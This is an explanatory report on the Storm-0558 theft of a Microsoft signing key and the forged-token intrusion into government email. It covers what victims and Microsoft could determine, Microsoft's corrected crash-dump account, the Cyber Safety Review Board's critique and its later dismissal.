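The State Department could tell from its records that someone was reading its mail, whose mail it was, and roughly when the reading began. Federal log retention rules helped with the date. US agencies must keep Microsoft audit logs for at least 12 months in active storage and another 18 months in an archive, according to CISA and the FBI. An agency that follows these rules can search much further back than the 30 days that limited Microsoft's own estimate of when the campaign began.

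Those records did not show how the intruder had got in. The department would also have seen an unfamiliar AppID if malware had copied a token from an official's laptop, if someone had used a stolen password with an unusual mail program, or if an employee had installed an unapproved mail program. The department could not use the log to tell these cases apart, and only Microsoft could see which key had signed the token.

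Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen credentials or compromised a device, which was a reasonable guess given the evidence the department could provide.

The disk of the rented server was the only important piece of evidence that came from neither the department's logs nor Microsoft. It gave investigators information about the group's attempts to get in and what it did afterwards. The State Department could get a copy because the server was in the United States and a government can use legal process to demand one. A private company that found the same entries in its log would have had to persuade the police to demand it.

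## What other victims, and Microsoft itself, could not find out

Most of Storm-0558's other victims lacked the premium log that the State Department had, so they heard about the theft from Microsoft and had to investigate it with less evidence. Microsoft had far more evidence than any customer but could not work out how the group had got the signing key.

The table shows how far each party could answer the six questions that a customer faces after a provider failure.

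| Question | State Department | Commerce Department | British victims | Personal account holders | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was I accessed? | Yes, for 12 of 13 accounts | Only from Microsoft's notice | Only from Microsoft's notices | Only from Microsoft or the FBI | Yes, after the State Department called |
| What was taken? | Largely: about 60,000 emails | In part, from logs that Microsoft shared | Could not tell | Could not tell | In part; it had no record of mailbox reads at Commerce |
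| Since when? | 13 June | Microsoft gave 21 June, then 6 June | Could not check Microsoft's account | Could not tell | 15 May, possibly earlier |
| By what route? | Could not tell | Could not tell | Could not tell | Could not tell | Forged tokens, but not how the group got the key |
| Is it over? | Could watch its log | Could watch once Microsoft switched the log on | Could watch once Microsoft switched the log on | Could not tell | Probably; it saw the group try to get back in |
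| Is the cause fixed? | Could not tell | Could not tell | Could not tell | Could not tell | Yes for the faulty token check, unknown for the theft of the key |

### The Commerce Department

Microsoft notified the Commerce Department on 23 June, a week after hearing from the State Department. Later logs put the group's first access to Commerce at 6 June rather than 21 June, so it had got in at least 17 days before Commerce was notified. That was a week before its first known access to the State Department. By Microsoft's account, the group was still taking data from Commerce five days after the State Department contacted Microsoft.

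Commerce contacted CISA immediately and asked Microsoft for its logs. Because Microsoft had no earlier records of mailbox reads for Commerce, some other record, which the Cyber Safety Review Board does not name, must have shown the access on 6 June.

The Commerce Department wanted to do its own assessment, including whether the group had reached any of the department's bureaus. Microsoft gave it parts of the audit logs for the affected accounts and a list of internet addresses to search for on its network. The Board found that this data was too incomplete for Commerce to make a full assessment. An address search can find a server that investigators already know about, but the group used several servers and sometimes placed them near its targets.

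Commerce also collected all affected users' devices, temporarily suspended their mailboxes and set up monitoring for related activity. The devices were the wrong place to look because the group had forged the tokens on its own machines, but Commerce could not have known that on 23 June, and Microsoft did not know it until 26 June.

### The British search for stolen tokens

Microsoft notified the first British organisation on 19 June. The company initially reported three affected accounts to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps British organisations deal with cyberattacks, and found more victims later.

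Based on Microsoft's first advice, the NCSC suspected that the group was stealing tokens from people's devices, particularly Apple iOS devices. It spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, but the theory led nowhere.

The stolen-token theory was still reasonable, since a thief could copy and use Microsoft's bearer tokens. The Board recommends that providers tie each token to a session or request, which would make stolen copies useless. Amazon Web Services already did something similar, signing each request so that the signature authorises only that action. If Microsoft's tokens had worked this way, investigators could have dropped the theory on the first day. The Board noted that some victims and responders spent significant time on it.

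The NCSC also had to decide whether to shut down the compromised mail systems. Shutting them down would have stopped the theft, but keeping them running would let the agency study the intrusion and make sure the group could not return if the repairs failed. By the second week Microsoft had revoked the key, and the NCSC began working out what the group had taken.

Without the fuller logging, the NCSC struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity. It gave the most sensitive victims individual briefings and asked them what Storm-0558 might have taken from their mailboxes. A victim can usefully describe what was in her mailbox, but she can't tell which messages the intruder copied.

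### Notices that customers could not check

Some organisations could not confirm the intrusion even after Microsoft had told them about it. Dark Reading's *Microsoft 'Logging Tax' Hinders Incident Response, Experts Warn* describes a human rights organisation that received a notice but found no sign of the intrusion in its logs. Steven Adair, president of the security firm Volexity, worked on the case. He blamed the organisation's E3 licence and called the incident "invisible to us", SC Media reported. The organisation had to take Microsoft's word for the intrusion and could not have told whether the notice was a mistake.

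Office 365 also kept sign-in logs for only seven days, according to Directions on Microsoft (2023), a publication about Microsoft's products and licences. Forged tokens leave no entry in those logs, but a customer needs the logs to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a stolen password. An Office 365 customer that heard about an intrusion 17 days after it began, as Commerce did, would already have lost the sign-in records for the first day.

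Organisations that received no notice also had to trust Microsoft. In July 2023 ITBusiness.ca reported that Microsoft had contacted every targeted or compromised organisation, and that any organisation that had not heard from it was therefore unaffected. This was probably right for the weeks that Microsoft could examine, because it could identify every forged token by the old key. In November 2023 Microsoft told the Board that its count of affected customers had not changed.

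The assurance is much weaker for the time before 15 May, which may be the start date only because Microsoft's logs went back no further. Microsoft did trace the group's first known server for this campaign to mid-May, which supports that date. But the Board reports that the group had previously used better-hidden networks, and that Microsoft believed an earlier disruption had forced it onto these simpler servers. The campaign may therefore have started earlier and only become easier to spot in mid-May. If the group had copied a mailbox in April and never gone back, the owner would probably have heard nothing.

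### Warnings that victims took for spam

Microsoft began notifying individuals around 4 July, more than two weeks after the State Department's call. It used text messages, emails to recovery addresses, pop-ups in its authenticator app and formal warnings about state-backed hackers. Some victims told the FBI that they had ignored these as possible spam. Others did not know that anyone had accessed their email.

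Congressman Don Bacon sits on the House Armed Services Committee and belongs to the House Taiwan Caucus, so he was an obvious target for Chinese intelligence. The first message he noticed from Microsoft was an email prompting him to change his password. He thought it looked strange and possibly fraudulent, so he ignored the link and changed the password directly. A month later the FBI told him that hackers had got into his personal email, but that his devices were secure and he had done nothing wrong, because the problem had started at Microsoft. At some point Microsoft sent him a second email with details of the intrusion, but its only advice on protecting his account was to change the password.

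The advice was useless against forged tokens, though it might have helped against the next attack. Bacon was also right to be suspicious, because the group turned to phishing after it lost the key, and phishers often send unexpected emails about passwords.

The FBI first tried to reach the officials who had the most sensitive information. After hearing how victims had treated Microsoft's messages, it decided to notify every account owner it had identified, with help from its field offices and other departments. It gave each owner the government's advisory and Microsoft's own analysis of the group. The Board later recommended a distinctive phone alert for serious cases, like the amber alerts that American phones display when a child goes missing.

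In Britain, Microsoft sent warnings to 63 high-profile people between 4 and 14 July, and the NCSC worried that some of them would ignore the warnings. In its first public post, on 11 July, Microsoft said it had already notified all affected customers. That may have been true of organisations, but warnings to individuals continued for another three days. The post also caught the Commerce Department unprepared because, according to the Board, Microsoft named the department as a victim without telling it beforehand.

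Legal limits also delayed help to some victims. Some of the personal accounts belonged to government employees, whose employers wanted to help them. Microsoft initially could not give the employers their names, and suggested that the government issue a warrant. Most people would not want an email company discussing their private accounts with their boss, but here the restriction held up help for people whom a foreign intelligence operation had probably targeted because of their jobs.

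Microsoft was also slow to talk to government investigators, and CISA made the first contact. Microsoft did not know the cause for some time and was reluctant to share data with CISA until it was more certain.

### The search for the stolen key

On 27 June, after recognising the forgeries, Microsoft gave the incident its highest urgency rating, which brought in senior leaders and the board of directors. It also began investigating how the attackers had obtained the key.

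Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft. One was that an insider had copied the key when Microsoft created it, and another was that an adversary had a quantum computer powerful enough to break the cryptography. Microsoft assigned teams to each hypothesis to try to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen in the same way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened today. Nine months later, this work was still going on.

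The most promising lead was an older intrusion. In April 2020 Microsoft completed its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a 5G mobile technology company. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had infected an Affirmed engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, which the engineer used on the infected device. The group captured an access token and replayed it to get into Microsoft's corporate network as the engineer. During this intrusion, between April and August 2021, the group looked through documents about identity systems and how Microsoft runs its cloud.

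Storm-0558 had used stolen tokens against Microsoft itself two years before British investigators, following Microsoft's advice, looked for token theft on people's phones.

Microsoft thinks the 2021 intrusion probably led to the theft of the key, mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by Storm-0558 into its network. The Board found no direct evidence for the link. The guess is plausible because the group was looking for identity information in 2021 and had an identity key in 2023. But the argument only works if Microsoft noticed every intrusion, and it had missed the infected laptop and about a month of forged tokens. Microsoft also looked for an insider and for a break-in at the signing system, and found evidence of neither.

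### The crash-dump explanation

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published what appeared to be an explanation of how the attackers got the key. It said the system that signs consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory that engineers use to find the fault. Such a copy can include private keys, so Microsoft's software is supposed to remove secrets from it. According to Microsoft, a race condition, an error that depends on the exact timing of two operations, left the key in the dump, and automatic checks missed it. The file then moved from the isolated production network to a debugging system on the corporate network, where the engineer's compromised account could reach it.

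Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the signing key's theft because of its retention policies, but it called its explanation "the most probable mechanism". It also marked three of the faults it described as corrected.

Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, commended Microsoft for tracing the breach to its source, but told CyberScoop (*Mystery solved?*) that the company had still not explained why one key worked across so many services. The Stack later quoted an admirer who thought the post had "reset the bar" for openness about security incidents. Wiz also praised the post, but reasoned that Microsoft had run out of evidence and would probably never have a definitive answer.

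Microsoft realised soon after publishing its account that parts of it were wrong. It had worked out how a key could have leaked through a crash dump, but had never found a crash dump containing the key. It corrected the post on 12 March 2024.

| Microsoft's account in September 2023 | Microsoft's correction in March 2024 |
|---|---|
| A crash dump from April 2021 contained the key | Microsoft has found no crash dump containing the key |
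| The race condition let the key into the crash dump | The race condition affected only whether the dump could leave the signing environment |
| Moving the dump to the debugging system was consistent with standard procedure | No rule prohibited it at the time, so it could have happened; the rules prohibit it today |
| Microsoft has corrected the scanning that missed the key | The scanning technology has limitations, which Microsoft will address as it discovers them |

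In the correction, Microsoft still gives a "leading hypothesis" that operational errors let key material out of the signing environment and that the group reached it in a debugging system through the engineer's account. This is the September account without its central piece of evidence. The Board reports that Microsoft no longer thought the crash dump theory more probable than its others. That is hard to reconcile with a leading hypothesis unless Microsoft had some other operational error in mind.

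Microsoft told the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate and that it had not decided when to issue a new one. When the Board followed up in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would disclose privileged legal advice. On 5 March 2024 it promised an update in the near future, and it published the correction a week later, 188 days after the original post. The Board cited the delay as one of its reasons for criticising Microsoft's security culture.

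### Why an unknown cause is worse

Early in the review, Microsoft told the Board that the errors in its September post were "not material". This view has some merit. The correction did not change the known victims or what they had to do, because they had nothing to install or switch off. Microsoft was also trying to close every route its investigators could think of, which could leave customers safer than if it had quickly found the real route and closed only that one, but only if the real route was among those they thought of.

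The Board disagreed with Microsoft. It argued that losing a signing key is far more serious when the company does not know how it happened, because it cannot tell whether it has fixed the weakness.

Wiz used the date in the September account to advise organisations to search their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. If the crash dump is only one possible explanation for the theft, the group could have stolen the key at any time after April 2016. This makes little difference for organisations' email, because the flaw in Exchange Online dates only from 2022. But applications for personal accounts had accepted the key all along, so starting their search in April 2021 could have left out up to five years.

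Knowing how a key was stolen also helps establish what else was taken. A dump from a single crash would presumably have exposed only the keys the program held at that moment. Without that explanation, there was no longer any reason to think the loss was so limited.

For six months, a customer deciding whether to keep sensitive mail with Microsoft could reasonably believe that the company had found and fixed the fault. This was false, and "not material" is a poor description of the error. Microsoft's public position had changed by June 2024, when its president, Brad Smith, told a US House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report, according to The Star's *Microsoft faces heat from US Congress over cybersecurity* (2024).

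Microsoft does not appear to have established a cause since. In September 2024 TechTarget reported that the investigation was still going on. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025), a progress report on its security programme, describes moving the signing keys into hardware security modules, devices that keep keys out of ordinary computer memory. It presents this and related changes as protection against the attack methods "that we suspect the actor used", which suggests that Microsoft still did not know how the key was stolen. *Securing our future* (2026), published in July 2026, does not mention the theft. As of June 2026, the page with the crash-dump account had not been updated since the March 2024 correction.

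The move to hardware security modules should keep keys out of crash dumps, whether or not that is how the 2016 key leaked. It may also block several of the other suspected routes, so Microsoft's customers are probably safer than they were in 2023. They still cannot find out whether Microsoft has closed the route the thieves actually used.

### How long Microsoft would have had to keep its logs

Microsoft could not settle the question because it lacked the records. In Recommendation 5, the Board asks cloud providers to log all access to their identity systems and to the private keys stored in them, and to analyse the logs continuously for signs of an intruder. It says providers should keep these logs while the key is in active use and for at least two years after it expires, and that at least ten years may be appropriate for some high-value logs.

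For the 2016 key, the result depends on what counts as expiry. If it means the end date of the certificate that Wiz found, the two extra years ran out on 4 April 2023, and a provider could have deleted all the logs about six weeks before the first known theft of mail. The requirement to cover "active use" might not have prevented this, because Microsoft considered the key inactive even though its services still accepted it.

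It makes more sense to count the retention period from the day services stop trusting the key. Microsoft finished replacing it on 29 June 2023, so the logs would have had to cover every access from April 2016 to June 2023. Microsoft would have had to keep them until the end of June 2025, when the oldest entries would have been more than nine years old.

According to Microsoft, its security logging standard now requires logs to be kept for at least two years, and its engineering teams were still adopting the standard in April 2025. If every team had followed that minimum in June 2023, the logs would have gone back to June 2021, covering about the last two months of the intrusion through the engineer's account but not its beginning or the crash in April 2021.

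A two-year minimum works much better for short-lived keys. The Board suggests replacing keys about once a month. Under Recommendation 5, a key that lasts a month needs only 25 months of logs, compared with more than nine years for the 2016 key. Microsoft says it now replaces its token-signing keys automatically. If it does so often enough, its two-year minimum would nearly satisfy the recommendation.

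Even a complete log of access to the key might not have solved the case. Such a log records which people and programs open the key store. If the key left in a crash dump, nobody opened the store to take it, and the staff who moved the file believed it contained no key. To trace that theft, Microsoft would have needed records of the files that left the signing environment and of who opened them on the debugging system. The Board's broader advice covers this by asking providers to collect evidence in both their production and corporate networks. A full access log with no suspicious entries would still have let Microsoft rule out the theories in which someone took the key directly from the store.

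## The Cyber Safety Review Board's verdict on Microsoft's security culture

Much of what outsiders know about the breach comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which took up the case in August 2023 and published its review in April 2024. The Board documented a series of technical errors, but its best-known conclusion is that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The evidence for the errors is strong, while the evidence about the culture is weaker and the best of it concerns two decisions that Microsoft made knowingly.

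### A panel that could only ask

In May 2021 President Joe Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up a board to study serious cyber incidents. The board was modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, according to Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*. The Microsoft case was the board's third review. DHS Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas also asked it to look at how cloud providers in general identify their users.

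Eight of the twelve members who took part were federal officials, from DHS, CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency, the Justice and Defense Departments and two White House offices. The other four worked for Verizon, Truist Bank, the Center for Internet Security and the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. CISA, the FBI and the NSA had all helped to investigate the intrusion, so some members were partly reviewing their own agencies' work. The board did find that federal security rules did not consistently require sound handling of keys, but it did not look into why the Commerce Department lacked the log that the State Department used.

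The Board gathered briefings and written answers from 20 organisations, including victims, investigators, security companies and Microsoft's cloud competitors Amazon, Google, Oracle and IBM. They all took part voluntarily, and the Board could not force anyone to answer. Its chair and deputy chair thanked Microsoft for its full cooperation, although the company had declined to answer one question, citing legal privilege.

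Readers can check only part of the evidence. Of the review's 179 footnotes, 45 contain only the word "Anonymized". These footnotes support some important statements, such as the finding that few if any other victims had the premium log and the warning that the group may have taken other keys. The Board probably had to promise anonymity to get some of this information, but readers outside the Board can't judge how good those sources were.

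### The seven grounds

The Board gave seven reasons for its judgement of Microsoft's culture:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that let the intrusion succeed.
2. It did not notice the theft of its signing key and had to hear about the intrusion from a customer.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. It let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect an infected laptop to its network in 2021.
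5. It left a false account of the key theft uncorrected for months.
6. Russian hackers got into its corporate email in a separate intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024.
7. So many people and governments depend on Microsoft that it has to meet the highest standards.

Microsoft should be held to a higher standard because so many customers depend on it, but that dependence does not show whether the company fell short. The Board did not investigate the Russian intrusion, which was outside its remit. Most of the case against Microsoft's security culture therefore rests on the company's errors, the comparison with other providers and its conduct after the breach.

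### Which control would have made a difference

The Board also recommended eight technical practices and claimed that each would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion if Microsoft had followed it, but some would have helped much more than others.

| Control | Likely effect in 2023 | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic replacement of old keys | Stops forgery with the 2016 key | The group might have stolen a newer key |
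| Check of the key's issuer | Keeps the group out of organisations' mail | Personal accounts stay open |
| Database of issued tokens | Stops forged tokens | Does not work for other companies' applications |
| Separate key for each customer | Limits a stolen key to one customer | Personal accounts may still share a key |
| Hidden marker in genuine tokens | Alerts Microsoft to forgeries | A careful forger may copy the marker |
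| Isolated key storage | May prevent the theft | Nobody knows how the theft happened |
| Tokens bound to one session or request | Spares investigators the search for copied tokens | A forger can bind a token to his own session |
| Logs that link tokens from the same login | Help customers notice tokens with no login behind them | Customers have to look |

Replacing the old key was the most obvious remedy, because Microsoft had planned to retire it and already replaced its enterprise keys automatically. How much this would have helped depends on how the group got the key. If the group copied it once, in 2021, monthly replacement would have made the copy useless, but a group that could get keys whenever it wanted would have taken the next one.

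The Board says that if Exchange Online had rejected consumer keys, the intrusion would have been far narrower and no organisation would have lost mail. This is right, but the intrusion might also have lasted longer. The State Department discovered it because the group had entered the department's mailboxes. If the key had opened only personal accounts, the department's alerts would not have fired, and Microsoft had not noticed the forged tokens by itself. The group could have gone on reading officials' private mail, which nobody was monitoring with a rule like Big Yellow Taxi.

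The hidden marker is data that the provider adds to every token according to a secret rule. A forger with a stolen key can produce a valid signature, but the provider can detect the forgery if the data is missing or wrong. The Board compares the marker to a canary in a coal mine, because a forger who studies enough genuine tokens might work out the rule.

The Board also advised providers to check tokens with the same library in all their services. This would not have prevented the mistake, because Microsoft's own library lacked the issuer check, and sharing that library would have left every service without it. It would have made the repair faster, since one update would have fixed every service.

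### How Google, Amazon and Oracle check requests

Google keeps a database with a unique identifier for each token it issues. The server accepts a token only if its signature is valid and its identifier is in the database. A thief with the signing key can forge a valid signature, but the server will reject the forged token unless the thief also breaks into the database.

Checking tokens against a database requires a lookup every time, which signed tokens were meant to avoid. Google still uses some tokens without a database entry, but it told the Board that it had shortened how long it accepts them and that it replaces its keys automatically where it can.

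Amazon Web Services avoids bearer tokens for these requests. Each user or role has its own secret, *K*, which never travels with the request. Under Amazon's published method, the customer's software uses a one-way function *f* to derive a narrower signing key and then signs the request:

*k* = *f*(*K*, date, region, service)

*s* = *f*(*k*, request)

Amazon repeats the calculation and compares the results. Someone who intercepts a signed request can at most repeat it, because any change to the request changes *s*. But Amazon needs the customer's secret, or a key derived from it, for this check, so a thief inside Amazon's systems could still do harm. The thief would have to steal the secrets of each customer he wanted to impersonate, whereas Storm-0558 needed only one key.

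Oracle requires each customer organisation to have its own pair of keys and to sign every request with the private half. If the private half stays with the customer, a thief who copied everything Oracle uses to check signatures could not forge a request. Of the three designs, this is the best defence against the kind of theft that Microsoft suffered. It makes the customer responsible for guarding the key, but the customer can at least examine its own systems if the key goes missing.

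The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft. Amazon's and Oracle's methods suit programs that call a cloud service, but not a person reading Hotmail on a borrowed computer, who won't have a private key with them. Google is the closest match, because it also runs email for consumers and organisations. The Board accepts that providers need different designs. It says only that each of the eight practices is used by at least one major provider, so possibly no competitor uses all of them.

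According to the Board, the other large providers strengthened their systems after Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign in which Chinese hackers broke into Google and dozens of other companies. Those hackers looked for the source code of login systems and information on how companies manage the keys behind them. In 2011, hackers broke into the security company RSA and stole the secrets that generated login codes for tens of millions of people. The Board treats both attacks as earlier attempts by the group behind the 2023 breach. Google linked Storm-0558 to Aurora only after Microsoft had disclosed the breach, so Microsoft could not have relied on that link in 2021. But Aurora had been public knowledge since 2010, and even without knowing which group was responsible, Microsoft could see that hackers wanted signing keys.

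### From a chain of errors to a culture

The Board concedes that any one of Microsoft's failings might be understandable by itself, but argues that together they point to a failure of culture. This argument is weaker than it looks, because almost any successful attack on a well-defended company involves a chain of errors, and the breach would not have happened if one of the defences had held.

In a hypothetical example, an intruder has to get past four independent controls, each of which fails 5% of the time at a careful company and 20% of the time at a careless one. A single attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, at the careful company and 0.2⁴, or 1 in 625, at the careless one. After a breach at either company, an investigator would find that all four controls had failed. After 1,000 attempts, the careful company has a 0.6% chance of having been breached and the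 careless one an 80% chance, so a breach is good evidence of carelessness. After a million attempts, the chance is above 99% at both, so a breach is very weak evidence of carelessness.

Microsoft counted 47 million phishing attacks against it in one year, but very few of them could have come from a skilled intelligence service. Nobody knows how many serious attempts it withstands, so the breach alone doesn't show whether the company was careless.

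Even a careful company can leave out an issuer check or fail to catch an infected laptop. The missing check was an accident rather than a decision, since the mail developers thought their library performed it. The infected laptop looks like an accident too. Microsoft told the Board that it checks the companies it buys, depending on how risky it considers the purchase, but these checks either did not happen or missed the malware.

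Microsoft's decision in 2021 to stop replacing consumer keys was defensible as a temporary measure, because an outage had just harmed customers and the theft of a key was only a possibility. Leaving replacement stopped for two years is much harder to defend. Microsoft could have set up a simple alert about the 2016 key's age while it worked on automation. This criticism does not depend on hindsight, because the key was past the retirement date Microsoft had already set.

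Microsoft also chose to delay correcting its September 2023 post, and criticism of that choice doesn't depend on hindsight either, because the company knew soon after publication that the post was wrong. These two decisions are the best evidence for the Board's verdict, since Microsoft put uninterrupted service ahead of security in the first and its own convenience ahead of what customers needed to know in the second.

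The Board had little direct evidence about Microsoft's internal culture. The Microsoft sources it names are company briefings and written answers. It accused Microsoft of having "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management", but it gave no figures for Microsoft's security spending and cited no internal budgets or messages. Its verdict seems fair for the people who managed the consumer signing keys and those who decided what to tell the public, but the Board had much less evidence about the rest of a very large company.

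### Competitors as witnesses

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, questioned the Board's independence at a House committee hearing on 13 June 2024. He confirmed that some of Microsoft's competitors had seats on the Board and Microsoft did not (Miller, 2024, *TRANSCRIPT*). He called it "probably a mistake" to appoint people who work for competitors of the company under review.

This objection is weakened by the Board's list of members who took part in the Microsoft review, which includes nobody from Amazon, Google, Oracle or IBM. Smith may have had other members in mind, since not everyone on the Board joined every review. He may also have counted Verizon as a competitor because it sells security services.

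The Board's reliance on competitors as witnesses is a better reason for doubt. Its descriptions of the Google, Amazon and Oracle designs each cite a meeting with that company, and the Board mentions no tests of its own. Smith told the committee that he didn't believe the Board had shown Microsoft what its competitors had said, though he wasn't certain. If he was right, Microsoft had no chance to dispute their accounts. Amazon's method is public and its customers use it daily, so a false account would not have gone unnoticed for long, but outsiders cannot inspect Google's database in the same way.

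To remedy this, the Board recommended that CISA ask the major providers every year which of the practices they follow and publish the results, including the names of any that refuse to answer. That would have covered Microsoft's competitors too.

Other critics thought the Board had been gentle. In *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, on his security design blog Shostack + Friends, Adam Shostack called the review a "well-earned rebuke" but rejected the word "blistering" because the Board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

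Smith also warned that the next company might be less willing than Microsoft to share everything with the Board. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the committee, had already said in his opening remarks that any attempt to obstruct the Board would speed up proposals to give it greater investigatory powers. The review relied on Microsoft's voluntary cooperation for many of its facts, and a provider with more to hide could have refused.

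### Microsoft's reply

In his written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (2024), Smith accepted responsibility and apologised to those affected. He said Microsoft was acting on all 16 of the Board's 25 recommendations that applied to it and had added 18 objectives of its own.

At the hearing Smith was less contrite about some details. Thompson asked why the State Department had found the intrusion and Microsoft had not. Smith answered, "that's the way it should work", because nobody can see everything and different organisations will notice different things. Thompson replied that the government paid Microsoft to find the culprits. Smith's answer does not suit this attack, because only Microsoft could see that a key it no longer used had signed the group's tokens, though it is reasonable for an attack on a customer's own network. The Record's *Microsoft president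 tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) describes him as accepting responsibility at times while deflecting criticism.

Smith said the late correction was the part of the review that surprised him most. His staff had told him the change of theory gave customers nothing they could act on. Representative Clay Higgins did not accept this as a fully honest answer. Smith later conceded Microsoft should have updated the post at least once more.

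Microsoft also tied its leaders' pay to security. From July 2024, cybersecurity alone would determine a third of the individual performance part of the annual bonus for its 16 most senior people, including chief executive Satya Nadella. Every employee would have to discuss security in the twice-yearly review with a manager. Changing pay is a more serious step than sending a memo, but the committee did not learn how large that part of the bonus was or who would judge whether an executive had earned it.

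Nadella told employees in a memo that if they had to choose between security and another priority, they should "do security". Bill Gates had given Microsoft's staff nearly the same instruction in 2002, and the Board quoted it as the standard from which the company had drifted.

Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen, was an early test of Microsoft's promise in May 2024 to put security above everything else. Microsoft announced the feature that same month. After security and privacy experts objected, it changed Recall in early June and postponed it hours after Smith's testimony, TechTarget reported. The Board had asked Microsoft to deal with such concerns before announcing a feature.

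### Evidence from outside the review

On the morning of the hearing, ProPublica published a former Microsoft employee's account. According to the lawmakers who cited it, he had warned the company's leaders about a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services, a login product, before researchers described it publicly in 2017. Microsoft chose not to fix the weakness, and Russian hackers used it in later stages of the 2020 SolarWinds attack. ProPublica's headline attributed to the employee the claim that Microsoft had put profit before security. Smith told the committee that he had not yet had a chance to read the article.

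The Board lacked this kind of evidence about Microsoft's culture, an insider's description of how the company weighed a security problem against business. But it is one former employee's account of decisions made years before the consumer key became a problem, and SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's Brad Smith acknowledges past security failures, outlines new initiatives* (2024) rightly reported it as a claim. Together with the stopped key rotation, the account makes the Board's verdict more believable.

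In the intrusion of January 2024, hackers whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard and the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service got into senior staff's email, including correspondence with government officials. Almost two months after its first disclosure, Microsoft said that the group had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. Members of the committee described the method as unsophisticated password spraying, in which hackers try common passwords on many accounts. Thompson said that basic security tools, which Microsoft had not switched on, would have stopped it.

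Midnight Blizzard got in through a weakness that Microsoft advises its own customers to close, so its intrusion is better evidence of poor security habits than Storm-0558's, which relied on a rare key and an obscure flaw. The Midnight Blizzard intrusion is weak evidence about whether Microsoft's reforms work, because the company had launched them only two months before it disclosed the intrusion.

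### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft calls these reforms the Secure Future Initiative, which it started in November 2023 and expanded after the Midnight Blizzard intrusion and again after the Board's review. In June 2024 Smith said that Microsoft was moving the keys of both its identity systems into hardware security modules, was adding hidden markers to its tokens, and had made progress on automatic key replacement and shared libraries. His examples did not include a database of issued tokens or separate keys for each customer, the two measures on the Board's list that do most to limit the damage once a thief has a valid key.

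All the progress figures are Microsoft's own. In April 2025 Microsoft said it had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, which measures effort rather than results. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025), the programme then had 28 objectives. The latest report, Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), says three objectives have reached their target, three are close to it and twelve have made significant progress. If the total is still 28, that leaves ten without a stated result. Three finished objectives is a modest number after two years and eight months of work, though Microsoft says its goals change along with the threats.

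Independent assessments of the programme are scarce, and nobody appears to have published an outside audit. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) matches the company's work to the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used set of security goals. This makes Microsoft's claims easier to compare with those of other companies, but Microsoft still does the measuring itself.

In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Rob Joyce (2024) credited Microsoft with significant effort to clear up old systems. Joyce had sat on the Board for the NSA, so his praise carries some weight, but he wrote it in April 2024, when the reforms had barely begun. In *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, Thurrott thought the company was sincere but rejected its claim to the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history. Microsoft had stopped developing its main products to work on security after Gates's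 memo, but it did not do so this time. The Board had asked Microsoft to consider a similar step, putting security ahead of new features until it had made substantial improvements.

### The Board after January 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day President Donald Trump returned to office, the acting DHS secretary, Benjamine Huffman, ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes his reason, a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". His memo did not name the Board, according to TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*, but it removed all the Board's members.

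The Board was then in the early stages of investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies. A dismissed member told Axios (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025) that the Board had needed a few years to work out how to conduct investigations. Katie Moussouris, a former member, expected that any successors would have to start again with little more than interview notes.

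A Columbia University computer scientist who had worked with two other DHS committees argued in *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025) that new appointees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. DHS does not seem to have appointed any new members who would test this prediction. Vasquez (2025) reported in Fortune that experts warned the dismissals could make it harder for companies to decide where to spend their security budgets.

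Dismissing a committee's members does not abolish the committee. In March 2025 DHS did abolish several committees, including its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members* (2025). Barnabi reported that Mark Warner, the vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, and other senators asked DHS to re-establish the Cyber Safety Review Board.

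As of late November 2026, no American body appears to have both the mandate and the members to conduct such a review. That month the White House announced a reorganisation of its cyber policy that would work through the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences* lists measures including a hiring drive at CISA and faster repair of dangerous flaws in federal systems, but no review board.

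CISA could take on part of the work. It investigated the 2023 intrusion alongside the State Department and has technical staff who understand cloud logs. But it lost about a third of its workforce after January 2025, and by late November 2026 it had added just over 200 people and expected to add more than 400. It would also have to review incidents in which its own staff had taken part.

Congress can question a provider in public, and at the 2024 hearing Smith gave answers that the Board had not obtained. But the members took most of their facts about the intrusion from the Board's review, which drew on months of interviews with Microsoft, its competitors and the victims.

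## What customers can see since the review: logs, disclosures and flaw reports

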